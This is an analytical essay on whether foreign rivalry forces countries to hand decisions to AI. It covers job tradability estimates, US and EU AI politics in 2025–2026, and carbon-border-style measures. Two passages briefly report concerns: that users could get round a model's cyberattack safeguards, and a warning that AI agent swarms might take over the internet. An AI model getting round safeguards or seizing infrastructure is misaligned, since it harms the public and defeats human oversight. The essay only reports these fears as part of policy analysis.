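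For each industry, Jensen and Kletzer calculated a Gini coefficient that compares where the jobs are with where the demand is. The coefficient is 0 if jobs follow demand exactly and approaches 1 if they all cluster in one small place. In a country of two regions with equal demand, a 60–40 split of the jobs gives 0.1 and a 90–10 split gives 0.4. They treat anything below 0.1 as non-tradable, partly because most farming, mining and manufacturing industries score above that. About 28% of American workers were in occupations above this threshold.

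The method misclassifies some jobs. It counts manicurists as tradable because they cluster in big cities, although they have to work in person. Clerical work is spread evenly across the country, so the method classifies 93% of office and administrative jobs as non-tradable, although a clerk in another country could do many of them. When Jensen and Kletzer instead scored occupations on their tasks, such as using computers or caring for people, 64% of those jobs fell in the most tradable group.

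Princeton economist Alan Blinder used his own judgement to classify 817 occupations in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007). He asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues, and whether the whole group could move abroad. He estimated that 22%, 26% or 29% of jobs could go offshore, depending on where he drew the line. A human resources professional who ranked the occupations separately agreed with him on whether a job was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) used a survey of workers and also estimated that roughly a quarter of jobs were offshorable.

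These are estimates of how many jobs could move abroad, and far fewer did. *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. The jobs Blinder thought most at risk had shifted towards working from home within the United States. Ozimek wrote the study for Upwork, a company that sells remote work, but the employment figures come from the Census Bureau.

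### Sorting twelve uses of AI

The concentration column below gives Jensen and Kletzer's result for the closest American industry. "Low" means a Gini coefficient under 0.1, and "high" means 0.3 or more. The other columns are rough judgements.

| Use of AI | Do rivals take customers? | Do rivals threaten security? | Can foreigners supply it? | Concentration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and intelligence | No | Yes | Partly, through arms sales | High | Exposed |
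| Frontier AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Exposed |
| Software | Yes | Partly, through cyberattacks | Yes | Middle to high | Exposed |
| Finance | Yes, in trading and investment | Little | Mostly | High for securities, low for banks | Mostly exposed |
| Manufacturing | Yes | Partly, in arms and vital supplies | Yes, as imported goods | Mostly middle or high | Exposed |
| Media | Yes, in film; less in local news | Little | Yes | High for film, low for newspapers | Mixed |
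| Medicine | Little | Little | Partly, such as reading scans | Low | Mostly sheltered |
| Schooling | Little | No | Partly, such as tutoring | Low | Sheltered |
| Policing | No | Little | Software only | Low | Sheltered |
| Courts | Only in some commercial cases | No | Drafts only | Low | Mostly sheltered |
| Welfare decisions | No | No | Recommendations only | Low | Sheltered |
| Legislation | No | No | Drafts only | Low | Sheltered |

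The armed forces score high because soldiers live on large bases, so their place in the table depends only on the security test. Jensen and Kletzer doubt that anyone would send national security work offshore. Their method also puts 96% of legal employment in tradable occupations, which Blinder thought was plainly wrong for judges.

The lower half of the table includes many of the decisions most important to self-government, such as what the law says, who goes to prison, who receives benefits and what children learn. A foreign government that hands these decisions to AI may save money, but doing so barely harms a country that leaves them to people.

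### An export manufacturer

Suppose a machine-tool maker sells €200 million worth of machines a year, mostly abroad, for a profit of €12 million. A foreign rival starts using AI for design, production planning and inspection, and cuts its costs and prices by 5%. If a law forbids the first firm to do the same, matching the rival's price would cost it €10 million a year, most of its profit. If it instead kept its price and lost 3% of its orders for every 1% it charged above the rival, its sales would fall by about 15%. After a few years of either outcome, the firm would have little money to develop new machines, and its owners and workers would probably both be asking for the law to be repealed.

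Now suppose the law requires only that a human manager decide every disciplinary case. With 50 cases a year, ten hours on each and a manager who costs €80 an hour, the rule costs €40,000, or 0.02% of sales, which is too little for any customer to notice. Blinder ranked occupations because he found industries too coarse a guide to what could move abroad. With AI, even occupations may be too coarse. The same factory must use AI for some decisions to stay competitive but can leave others to people indefinitely.

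### A court that keeps human judges

In 2025 Italy passed a law requiring that judges themselves interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and make the ruling. Suppose the judges who hear housing disputes in a region of a million people cost €10 million a year, and an AI system could do the job for €4 million. Keeping the judges then costs an extra €6 per inhabitant a year. That figure stays the same whatever courts in other countries do, because a tenant in Turin can't take a dispute over her flat to a court in Dubai. A foreign AI system could draft a judgment, but no bailiff would act on it unless an Italian court adopted it.

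The strongest pressure on such a court is likely to come from delay. If a judge takes two years to reach a case that an AI system could decide in a week, landlords and tenants may well demand the AI system. Voters can decide how to respond, for instance by paying for more judges, without losing anything to a rival country.

Commercial disputes face foreign competition because companies can specify in a contract which court or arbitrator will hear them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. A country that required human judges in every case might lose some of this business, though some companies might prefer a human judge. It could avoid most of the risk by exempting commercial cases and keeping the rule for criminal, family and housing cases.

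### Indirect pressure on sheltered services

Exporters buy services from sheltered parts of the economy, so restraint there can raise their costs:

rise in the exporter's costs = the service's share of those costs × the rise in its price

If legal, accounting and similar services make up 5% of the machine-tool maker's costs, and limits on AI make them 20% more expensive than abroad, its costs rise by 1%. If it passed this increase on to customers, it would lose about 3% of its orders, on the earlier assumption. That loss matters, and many such services also face foreign competition. *The Tradability of Services* (Gervais and Jensen, 2013) found that counting tradable services nearly doubles the American economy's exposure to trade. Criminal trials and primary schools are hardly a direct cost to exporters, although firms help pay for them through taxes.

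A second objection is that those taxes fall if exposed industries shrink, which is a good reason to be careful about limits on exporters. In sheltered services, however, restraint might protect the tax base if the AI comes from abroad. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, gives the example of an accounting firm that replaces local work with a foreign AI agent. The firm serves more clients per paid hour, but part of what those clients pay now leaves the country. If trade balances and exporters use no foreign agents, Levy Yeyati's model reduces to

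national income = tradable output ÷ (*a* + *b* × *m*)

where *a* is the share of spending that goes on tradable goods, *b* the share that goes on local services that can use AI, and *m* the share of those services' revenue that goes to foreign AI suppliers. Suppose a country produces €30 billion of tradable goods, with *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.4. Its income is €100 billion if *m* is zero and about €88 billion if *m* is 0.1. It would have to produce 13% more tradable goods to make up the difference.

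In this example, wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept, so displaced workers don't make exports cheaper and tradable output stays fixed. Residents might still consume more if AI made local services cheap enough, but that largely depends on how much of the saving the AI supplier keeps. Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that if foreign suppliers capture more than about 15% of the saving, further AI use in local services lowers the country's real value added, however cheap the AI is to run. The threshold for exporters is about 66%, because AI can help them sell more and so earn the foreign currency to pay for the AI. Nobody has measured what share suppliers keep. A country with its own AI companies would lose much less.

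### When AI makes a local service tradable

Blinder assumed that there would be no technological breakthroughs, such as one that let Princeton students learn economics from a hologram of a professor in Bangalore. An AI tutor running on a foreign server comes fairly close to that and doesn't need the professor. Ozimek thought that American freelancers kept their American clients partly because they shared a language and culture, but a model trained on vast amounts of American text is at little disadvantage in either.

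World Trade Organization simulations, as summarised by WITA, an American trade-policy association, project that trade in digitally deliverable services will rise by 42% by 2040. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) adds that production could become much more mobile as it needs less human labour, so taxing or regulating AI in one country might drive production elsewhere. Some of the table's lower rows could therefore move up within a few years, most obviously tutoring and routine medical advice.

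The law ties many decisions to a territory even when the work behind them can be done abroad. An American hospital can send a scan to a radiologist overseas at night, but the doctor who signs the final report generally needs a licence from the patient's state, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, doesn't pay for services performed abroad. A school district or welfare office chooses what software it buys, and can require in the contract that an official makes each decision. Only a legislature can pass a statute, whoever drafted it. A government can also put conditions on foreign AI services that its citizens buy directly.

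These ties keep the authority to decide at home, but they don't ensure that officials there use their own judgement. A caseworker who has two minutes for each benefit claim will probably approve whatever a foreign system recommends, and the claimant is then no better off than if the system had decided alone. Restraint of AI in services sheltered from foreign competition therefore needs rules on officials' workload and their freedom to disagree with the software, as well as a rule about who signs the decision.

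Governments may also delegate to AI because others do, even when no market forces them to. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations often copy one another when they are unsure what works, partly to look modern and legitimate. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and review its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Other governments may imitate it to avoid looking backward. A month earlier Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had said that officials shouldn't spend their time on tasks that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. His argument was about the cost and quality of the state, and would have been just as strong if no other country used AI. Voters can reverse such policies without their country losing customers or security, which is harder in domains exposed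 to foreign competition.

### Why military delegation is the hardest case

In war, a rival can gain directly from taking people out of decisions. Russia and Ukraine jam the radio links between each other's drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. Software that finds targets faster than an enemy's staff officers can is also useful. A country that refrains from using such systems may lose soldiers or territory, and it can't make up for that with a subsidy or a tariff.

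Some democratic restraint survives here too. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules requiring that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It came largely from a Democratic bill, and the Republican majority accepted it. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and does not ban AI in nuclear targeting.

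The difference between nuclear launch and other uses fits the security test quite well. A country whose submarines can retaliate after any attack gains almost nothing by deciding a few minutes sooner, so it can keep people in charge of launches regardless of what its rivals do. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond. Military payroll and recruitment are more like the work of a welfare office than combat, and an army could leave those decisions to people with little risk.

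Human approval may also mean little in practice. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). If a system proposes 100 targets an hour, one officer has 36 seconds to check each. Giving the officer ten minutes for each target would restore the judgement but lose most of the speed, which a commander facing a faster enemy will be reluctant to give up.

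Governments have therefore sought agreement on military AI more than on uses such as AI in schools, with modest results so far. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that week without binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that leading developers, including Russia and the United States, want fewer restrictions.

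Delegating military force to AI also matters for self-government at home, because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with autonomous weapons would depend less on soldiers' consent. Foreign rivals give a country the strongest reason to delegate in the military, so it could lose this check even if it kept human judges, teachers and legislators.

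## How the rivalry argument has worked in AI politics since 2025

Since 2025, politicians in the United States and Europe have often opposed restraints on AI by arguing that a rival would gain. They rarely say which uses of AI they mean, although a classroom chatbot and an attack drone face very different foreign competition. It is also hard to tell from a speech whether the argument had any effect. It decided an outcome only if it persuaded people who would otherwise have chosen differently, and many who used it had other reasons for wanting the same result.

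### The Senate keeps state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz changed it so that states would have to stop regulating AI to receive certain federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would hold American companies back against China. Daniel Castro, of a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that the country was in a "global race" and shouldn't shackle its companies. The ban was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

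The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes broad opposition that included most Republican governors and a group of parents whose children had died after online harms. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for laws like Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations. She then abandoned that version and proposed removing the whole ban.

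These opponents could make their case without denying that China was a rival. They could point to children and singers whom state laws already protected, while the promised gain against China was distant and hard to measure. The argument probably did better than the lopsided vote suggests, because Cruz voted for removal only after his compromise collapsed. He thought the compromise could have passed easily with Blackburn's support.

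### Federal pressure without a statute

Republicans looked for another way to override state AI laws that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

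Trump also asked for a draft federal law to override state AI rules, but told his advisers to exempt rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and rules on states' own use of AI. The data centre exemption is odd if the aim is to beat China, because a state that blocks data centres directly limits the country's computing power, while a state that regulates hiring software hardly affects it. The exemptions make more sense as domestic politics, since concern about child safety had just helped defeat the ban in the Senate and many towns were fighting data centres. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules, which would be a reason to override them even if China had no AI industry.

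Colorado was the first state whose AI law the federal government tried to overturn. The law, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department mainly argued that the law forced companies to discriminate by race and sex, but it added that the law "jeopardizes the United States' position as the global AI leader", as Mekelburg (2026) reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and in May it passed a much narrower one. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares the two:

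| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discriminatory results | Yes | No |
| Detailed impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Telling people that AI is involved | In any interaction with an AI system | Only in important decisions |
| Explanation after a refusal | Detailed | In plain language, within 30 days |
| Human review of the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

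Most of the pressure for this repeal came from inside Colorado, although it looks like a response to competition and federal pressure. KUNC (2026), a local radio station, reported that five leading Democrats, including the attorney general who had to defend the law, had persuaded the legislature a year earlier to delay it. A group convened by the governor had published its plan for a weaker law before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably sped up the vote, which LawFuel reports was 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. The new law kept the right to human review, one of the most valuable parts of the original for anyone worried about delegation to AI.

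No court has yet accepted that the president or a federal agency can cancel state AI laws in this way. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at every step that they can't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In Congress, the argument about American leadership was used to support a bill that would regulate AI. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a framework that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would require the largest developers to accept independent audits and report serious safety incidents. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, as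 quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let states keep stricter rules.

### A restraint that nobody voted for

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get round the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the United States had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. The government reversed the order within about three weeks.

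After a year of calling regulation a gift to China, the US government imposed one of the strictest limits on AI that any American company had faced. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government used export law because the country has no safety law for AI. An order Trump issued the same month let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review.

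The withdrawal doesn't count as democratic restraint, because no legislature, court or electorate took part in it. The order was also meant to control which foreigners could use the models, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called that month for compulsory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration used "exactly that authority" days later. But a law of the kind Amodei proposed could set a published standard and let a company appeal, while an order to one company under export law does neither.

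They also argue that the ban helps America's competitors. The day after the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released a freely downloadable model and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Z.ai could not have built the model in a day, so the ban affected only how it was marketed. A longer-term benefit to competitors is more plausible, since a foreign business that has lost its AI supplier in an evening has good reason to keep a second one.

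### The September slowdown debate

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune). Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. He thought one company slowing down alone wouldn't be enough, so he asked for common standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk indicated agreement.

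Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an AI moratorium within two days. Johnson said that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Trump argued that "whoever wins AI wins".

One way to judge how much the rivalry argument mattered is to look at each speaker's reasons for opposing a slowdown that had nothing to do with China. Trump also called the danger a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. Someone who believes that would reject a slowdown even if China were not competing. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer companies, and told him to slow down by himself if he was worried. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the risks are exaggerated,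 and he would presumably sell fewer chips if companies slowed down.

Johnson's reasoning depends much more on China. He wanted company leaders and politicians to meet at the White House and find "the right balance", and he gave China as the reason for ruling out a moratorium. He controlled which bills reached a vote in the House. But two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves, which suggests that he had little interest in rules anyway. Garekar found no firm plan in Congress that Johnson could have blocked. The China argument probably helped him justify inaction, but there is no good evidence that the argument caused it.

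The rivalry argument's effect on the companies is easier to see. For years the leading American laboratories had said they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and argued against it in May 2025. He then backed a slowdown in 2026. The United States was competing with China throughout, so the rivalry can't by itself explain these changes. Amodei still called the chance that China would carry on regardless the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, and he wanted tighter limits on chip exports to reduce that chance.

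Those limits made it harder to win support for the proposal in Beijing. In the state-run Global Times, Chinese commentators treat Amodei and Johnson as two sides of one campaign to hold China back (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). European governments were not encouraging either, and said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

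### Slotkin's answer to the China objection

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue, so the result wasn't a verdict on the rivalry argument. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, so investors still seem to have expected consequences.

On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centres, and an end to sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she presented the plan as a matter of national security and wants a joint committee of Congress like the one that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946. *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*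 (McNamara, 2026) reports that her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights.

Slotkin accepts Johnson's premise that a pause is dangerous if China catches up, and tries to slow China too with a chip ban. In Gan's simulations, a leading country could pause alone for about a year before its follower overtook it, and a follower with fewer chips would presumably need longer. But the ban may not slow China much. After the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips.

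Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls helped China by forcing it to build cheaper models. Their main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Among the top models there, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. These figures measure how popular cheap models are with one group of customers, so they don't show that Chinese companies would have done worse with more American chips.

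### Europe delays the wrong rules

In the EU, the argument has been more about prosperity than survival, and the feared rival is often the United States. In September 2025, Mario Draghi called for a pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Two months later, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly to help European firms compete and partly because the technical standards firms needed weren't ready. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

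The rivalry argument delayed the law here but did not get it repealed. This is the clearest case of fear of falling behind changing a law that a legislature had already passed, although the missing standards might have forced some delay anyway.

The high-risk list covers schools, hiring, public benefits, policing and courts. Hiring can matter to exporters, but the rest are mostly services that no foreign rival can take away. The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, where international competition is fiercest, stayed on schedule, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A government worried about losing a technological race would have delayed those rules and kept the high-risk ones on schedule. The choice makes more sense as relief for European businesses, because thousands of them use high-risk systems, while most of the companies that build the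 leading models are American.

Europe's record on liability is also mixed. The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability law in October 2025. But a separate law, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, makes developers liable for defective AI systems, just as manufacturers are for other products.

### What China restrains

The rivalry argument usually includes the claim that China won't restrain its own companies. The 2023 rules on generative AI that Abiri cites contradict this claim, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite earlier rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022). A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and companies had done this for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Other rules limit how algorithms manage workers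 and how long children can use some services.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far when they conclude that, if American caution depended on China reciprocating, "the reciprocity had already been there". Most of these rules govern what the public can see and use, and the 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could obey all of them and still train the most powerful model it could afford. China's example is therefore a good answer to the claim that labels, registration or child protection would lose the race, but Johnson was objecting to a halt in development, and China has adopted nothing like that.

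China's chip policy is also ambiguous evidence of whether it is racing. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country that put the AI race above everything else wouldn't turn down better American chips. But a government that expects a long contest, and doubts that American supplies will last, might sensibly accept weaker chips now to build its own industry.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The controls would limit who gets Chinese technology but would not reduce delegation to AI inside China. The United States has already used export controls to keep AI from foreigners, and each country can read the other's moves as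 proof that the other is racing.

### What voters say about the race

American voters mostly choose caution over speed when pollsters ask about the tradeoff. In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose speed. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for more regulation.

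Gallup's question didn't mention a rival. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter AI rules, came closer by asking voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who cared most about national security had a reason to choose it too.

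Neither poll measured whether voters would accept limits on AI if China then took the lead, which is the trade-off Johnson's argument implies. Support would probably be lower, and it would depend on the limit. In a July 2026 Fox News poll, 70% of registered voters opposed building AI data centres in their area, more than a year after politicians began to present such projects as part of a race with China. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who campaigns against new data centres, wants China to lose the AI race and also wants towns to have the final say over what is built there.

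## Whether border measures and market access can make restraint hold

A country that wants to keep its limits on AI can make foreign firms meet the same limits before they sell to its customers. If its market is large enough, the argument goes, it can restrain delegation to AI well beyond its borders without a treaty. The most developed version of this idea comes from climate policy, where the EU has started to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods.

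### How the EU's carbon border charge works

A border adjustment is a charge or condition on imports that puts them under the same burden as domestic output. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* gives this as the purpose of the EU's charge: producers outside the EU should face the same carbon costs as those inside when they sell there. The charge entered its definitive phase on 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to S&P Global. In its simplest form,

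charge = tonnes of embedded carbon × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

Suppose making a shipment of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne and the foreign mill has already paid €20 a tonne at home, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 20) = €120. The European Commission set the actual EU price at €75.36 a tonne for the first quarter of 2026.

Most importers will pay much less than the full charge at first. EU factories still get many of their emission allowances free, so importers get a matching discount. The discount depends on a benchmark for each product, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*. If the benchmark for this steel were 1.4 tonnes of emissions, the importer would get a discount for 97.5% of that amount in 2026 and pay for only 0.635 tonnes. The charge would fall from €160 to about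 €51, before any deduction for carbon prices paid abroad. ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets, reports that free allowances shrink by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027. Under the original schedule, they end in 2034.

Foreign governments have a reason to copy the EU's carbon pricing, because it lets them collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. In November 2026 the EU set rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad and recognised Turkey's new trading scheme (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Britain will start its own border charge in January 2027 and plans to exempt EU goods (Silva 2026, *UK proposes CBAM exemption for EU, EEA, Swiss steel*). Britain already had a carbon price, so Turkey is the better example of a market spreading its rules without a treaty.

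The charge protects EU producers only in their home market. When a Spanish mill sells steel in Brazil, it has paid the EU's carbon price and its Brazilian rival has not. The EU could refund the carbon cost on exports, but other countries might treat the refund as an illegal subsidy, and mills would have less reason to cut emissions from the steel they export. The Commission has instead proposed a temporary fund for energy-intensive industries, according to EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025).

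Manufacturers that use steel have a related problem, because a European maker of washing machines pays more for its steel while imported washing machines are exempt from the charge. EU negotiators therefore agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the charge in 2028 to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium, which would raise the value of the imports covered from about €111 billion to €265 billion a year (Silva (2026), in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the deal formally.

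### How much leakage a border charge prevents

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The average leakage rate was 14% without a border charge and 6% with one. After controlling for the studies' different assumptions, which explained some of that gap, they found that the charge lowered the rate by 6 percentage points. The published version, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), found that charges worked best when they covered all industries and included refunds for exporters.

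Without a border charge, no estimate was above 41%, so in these models most of a country's carbon cut remains even if it acts alone. A border charge moves part of the burden to countries outside the group, and the three studies that reported worldwide economic welfare found that the charge lowered it, not counting the benefits of a cooler climate.

These results come from simulations. When Branger and Quirion wrote, studies of actual outcomes under Europe's carbon market had found no leakage. That finding is only partly reassuring, because carbon prices had mostly been low and factories had received generous free allowances.

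There is still very little evidence on the effects of the EU's new carbon border charge. EU imports of iron and steel were 65% above the usual level for the month in December 2025 and 27% below it in January 2026, according to an EY adviser quoted in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (Silva, 2026). Importers seem to have rushed to bring in steel before the charge began, though other steel tariffs may have contributed. If imports are normally about equal in December and January, the total for the two months was 19% above normal, so the January fall doesn't show a lasting shift. Importers don't have to hand over their first certificates until September 2027.

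### What a charge on AI would measure

An inspector can estimate the carbon emitted in making a shipment of steel from the fuel and electricity that the mill used. A machine tool made under human managers, however, could be identical to one whose maker let AI design it, plan its production and choose which workers to dismiss. Customs officers would have to rely on the maker's own records to tell how it was made.

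Even if companies kept honest records, regulators would need a unit for measuring how much they delegate to AI. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of delegation. A factory can use enormous amounts of it to simulate airflow without giving up any decision that matters to its workers, while software that picks people for dismissal may need hardly any, so a charge on computing would fall mostly on the simulation.

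A government could try to offset the rival's cost advantage instead. If AI lets a foreign firm cut its prices by 5%, an import charge of about 5% would cancel the cut. But officials would struggle to tell how much of the saving came from AI and how much from better management or cheaper electricity. The EU deals with missing carbon data by assigning default values to each country. A country that restrains AI could assign default values for AI savings in the same way, with a discount for foreign firms that passed an audit. These values would be guesses, and trading partners would probably see the charge as an ordinary tariff.

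Many limits on AI don't need a border charge. The EU adds a product to its extended list only if carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost and imports supply at least 10% of the EU market. A rule that a manager must decide every disciplinary case would fall far short of a similar 5% threshold, since it cost the machine-tool maker in the earlier example 0.02% of its sales. A ban on AI in design and production might meet the threshold, but that firm sold most of its machines abroad, where a border charge would not help.

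### Regulating AI services where people use them

Services are easier to regulate, because a rule can depend on where the service is used. Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that serve the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI if the system's output is used in the Union, so on paper, companies cannot avoid the Act by running the system abroad. Suppose a French company sends job applications to a contractor in Manila, whose software ranks them. The software never runs in Europe, but the company uses the ranking there, so the Act's rules on hiring systems will apply to the contractor.

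Nobody knows yet how well the EU's AI Act will work for hiring systems run from abroad, because the EU has postponed its rules on hiring. A French regulator can't easily inspect a server in Manila or collect a fine from a firm with no European assets, so it will probably have to put pressure on the firm's French client. The Act also does little about how imported goods are made. If a shoe factory in Vietnam lets an algorithm dismiss its workers and sells the shoes in Paris, the Act doesn't cover the dismissals, because they take effect in Vietnam.

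### The California and Brussels effects

Companies sometimes choose to apply a large market's rules everywhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California, and other states later adopted its standards. Vogel found that trade had, on balance, strengthened environmental rules. This pattern, the opposite of a race to the bottom, became known as the California effect.

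The law professor Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* lists the fields in which she documents it, including competition policy, environmental standards and data protection. The table applies her five conditions for the effect to two kinds of AI rule, and the ratings are rough judgements.

| Bradford's condition | Rules on how a company builds an AI product | Rules on who decides when people use it |
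|---|---|---|
| The market is large | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators have the skill and power to enforce the rules | Mostly | Less, because they would have to see inside workplaces |
| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Yes | Yes, though the EU has delayed many of them |
| The regulated activity can't easily move away | Yes, if the rule follows the user | Yes, for schools and courts; less for exporters |
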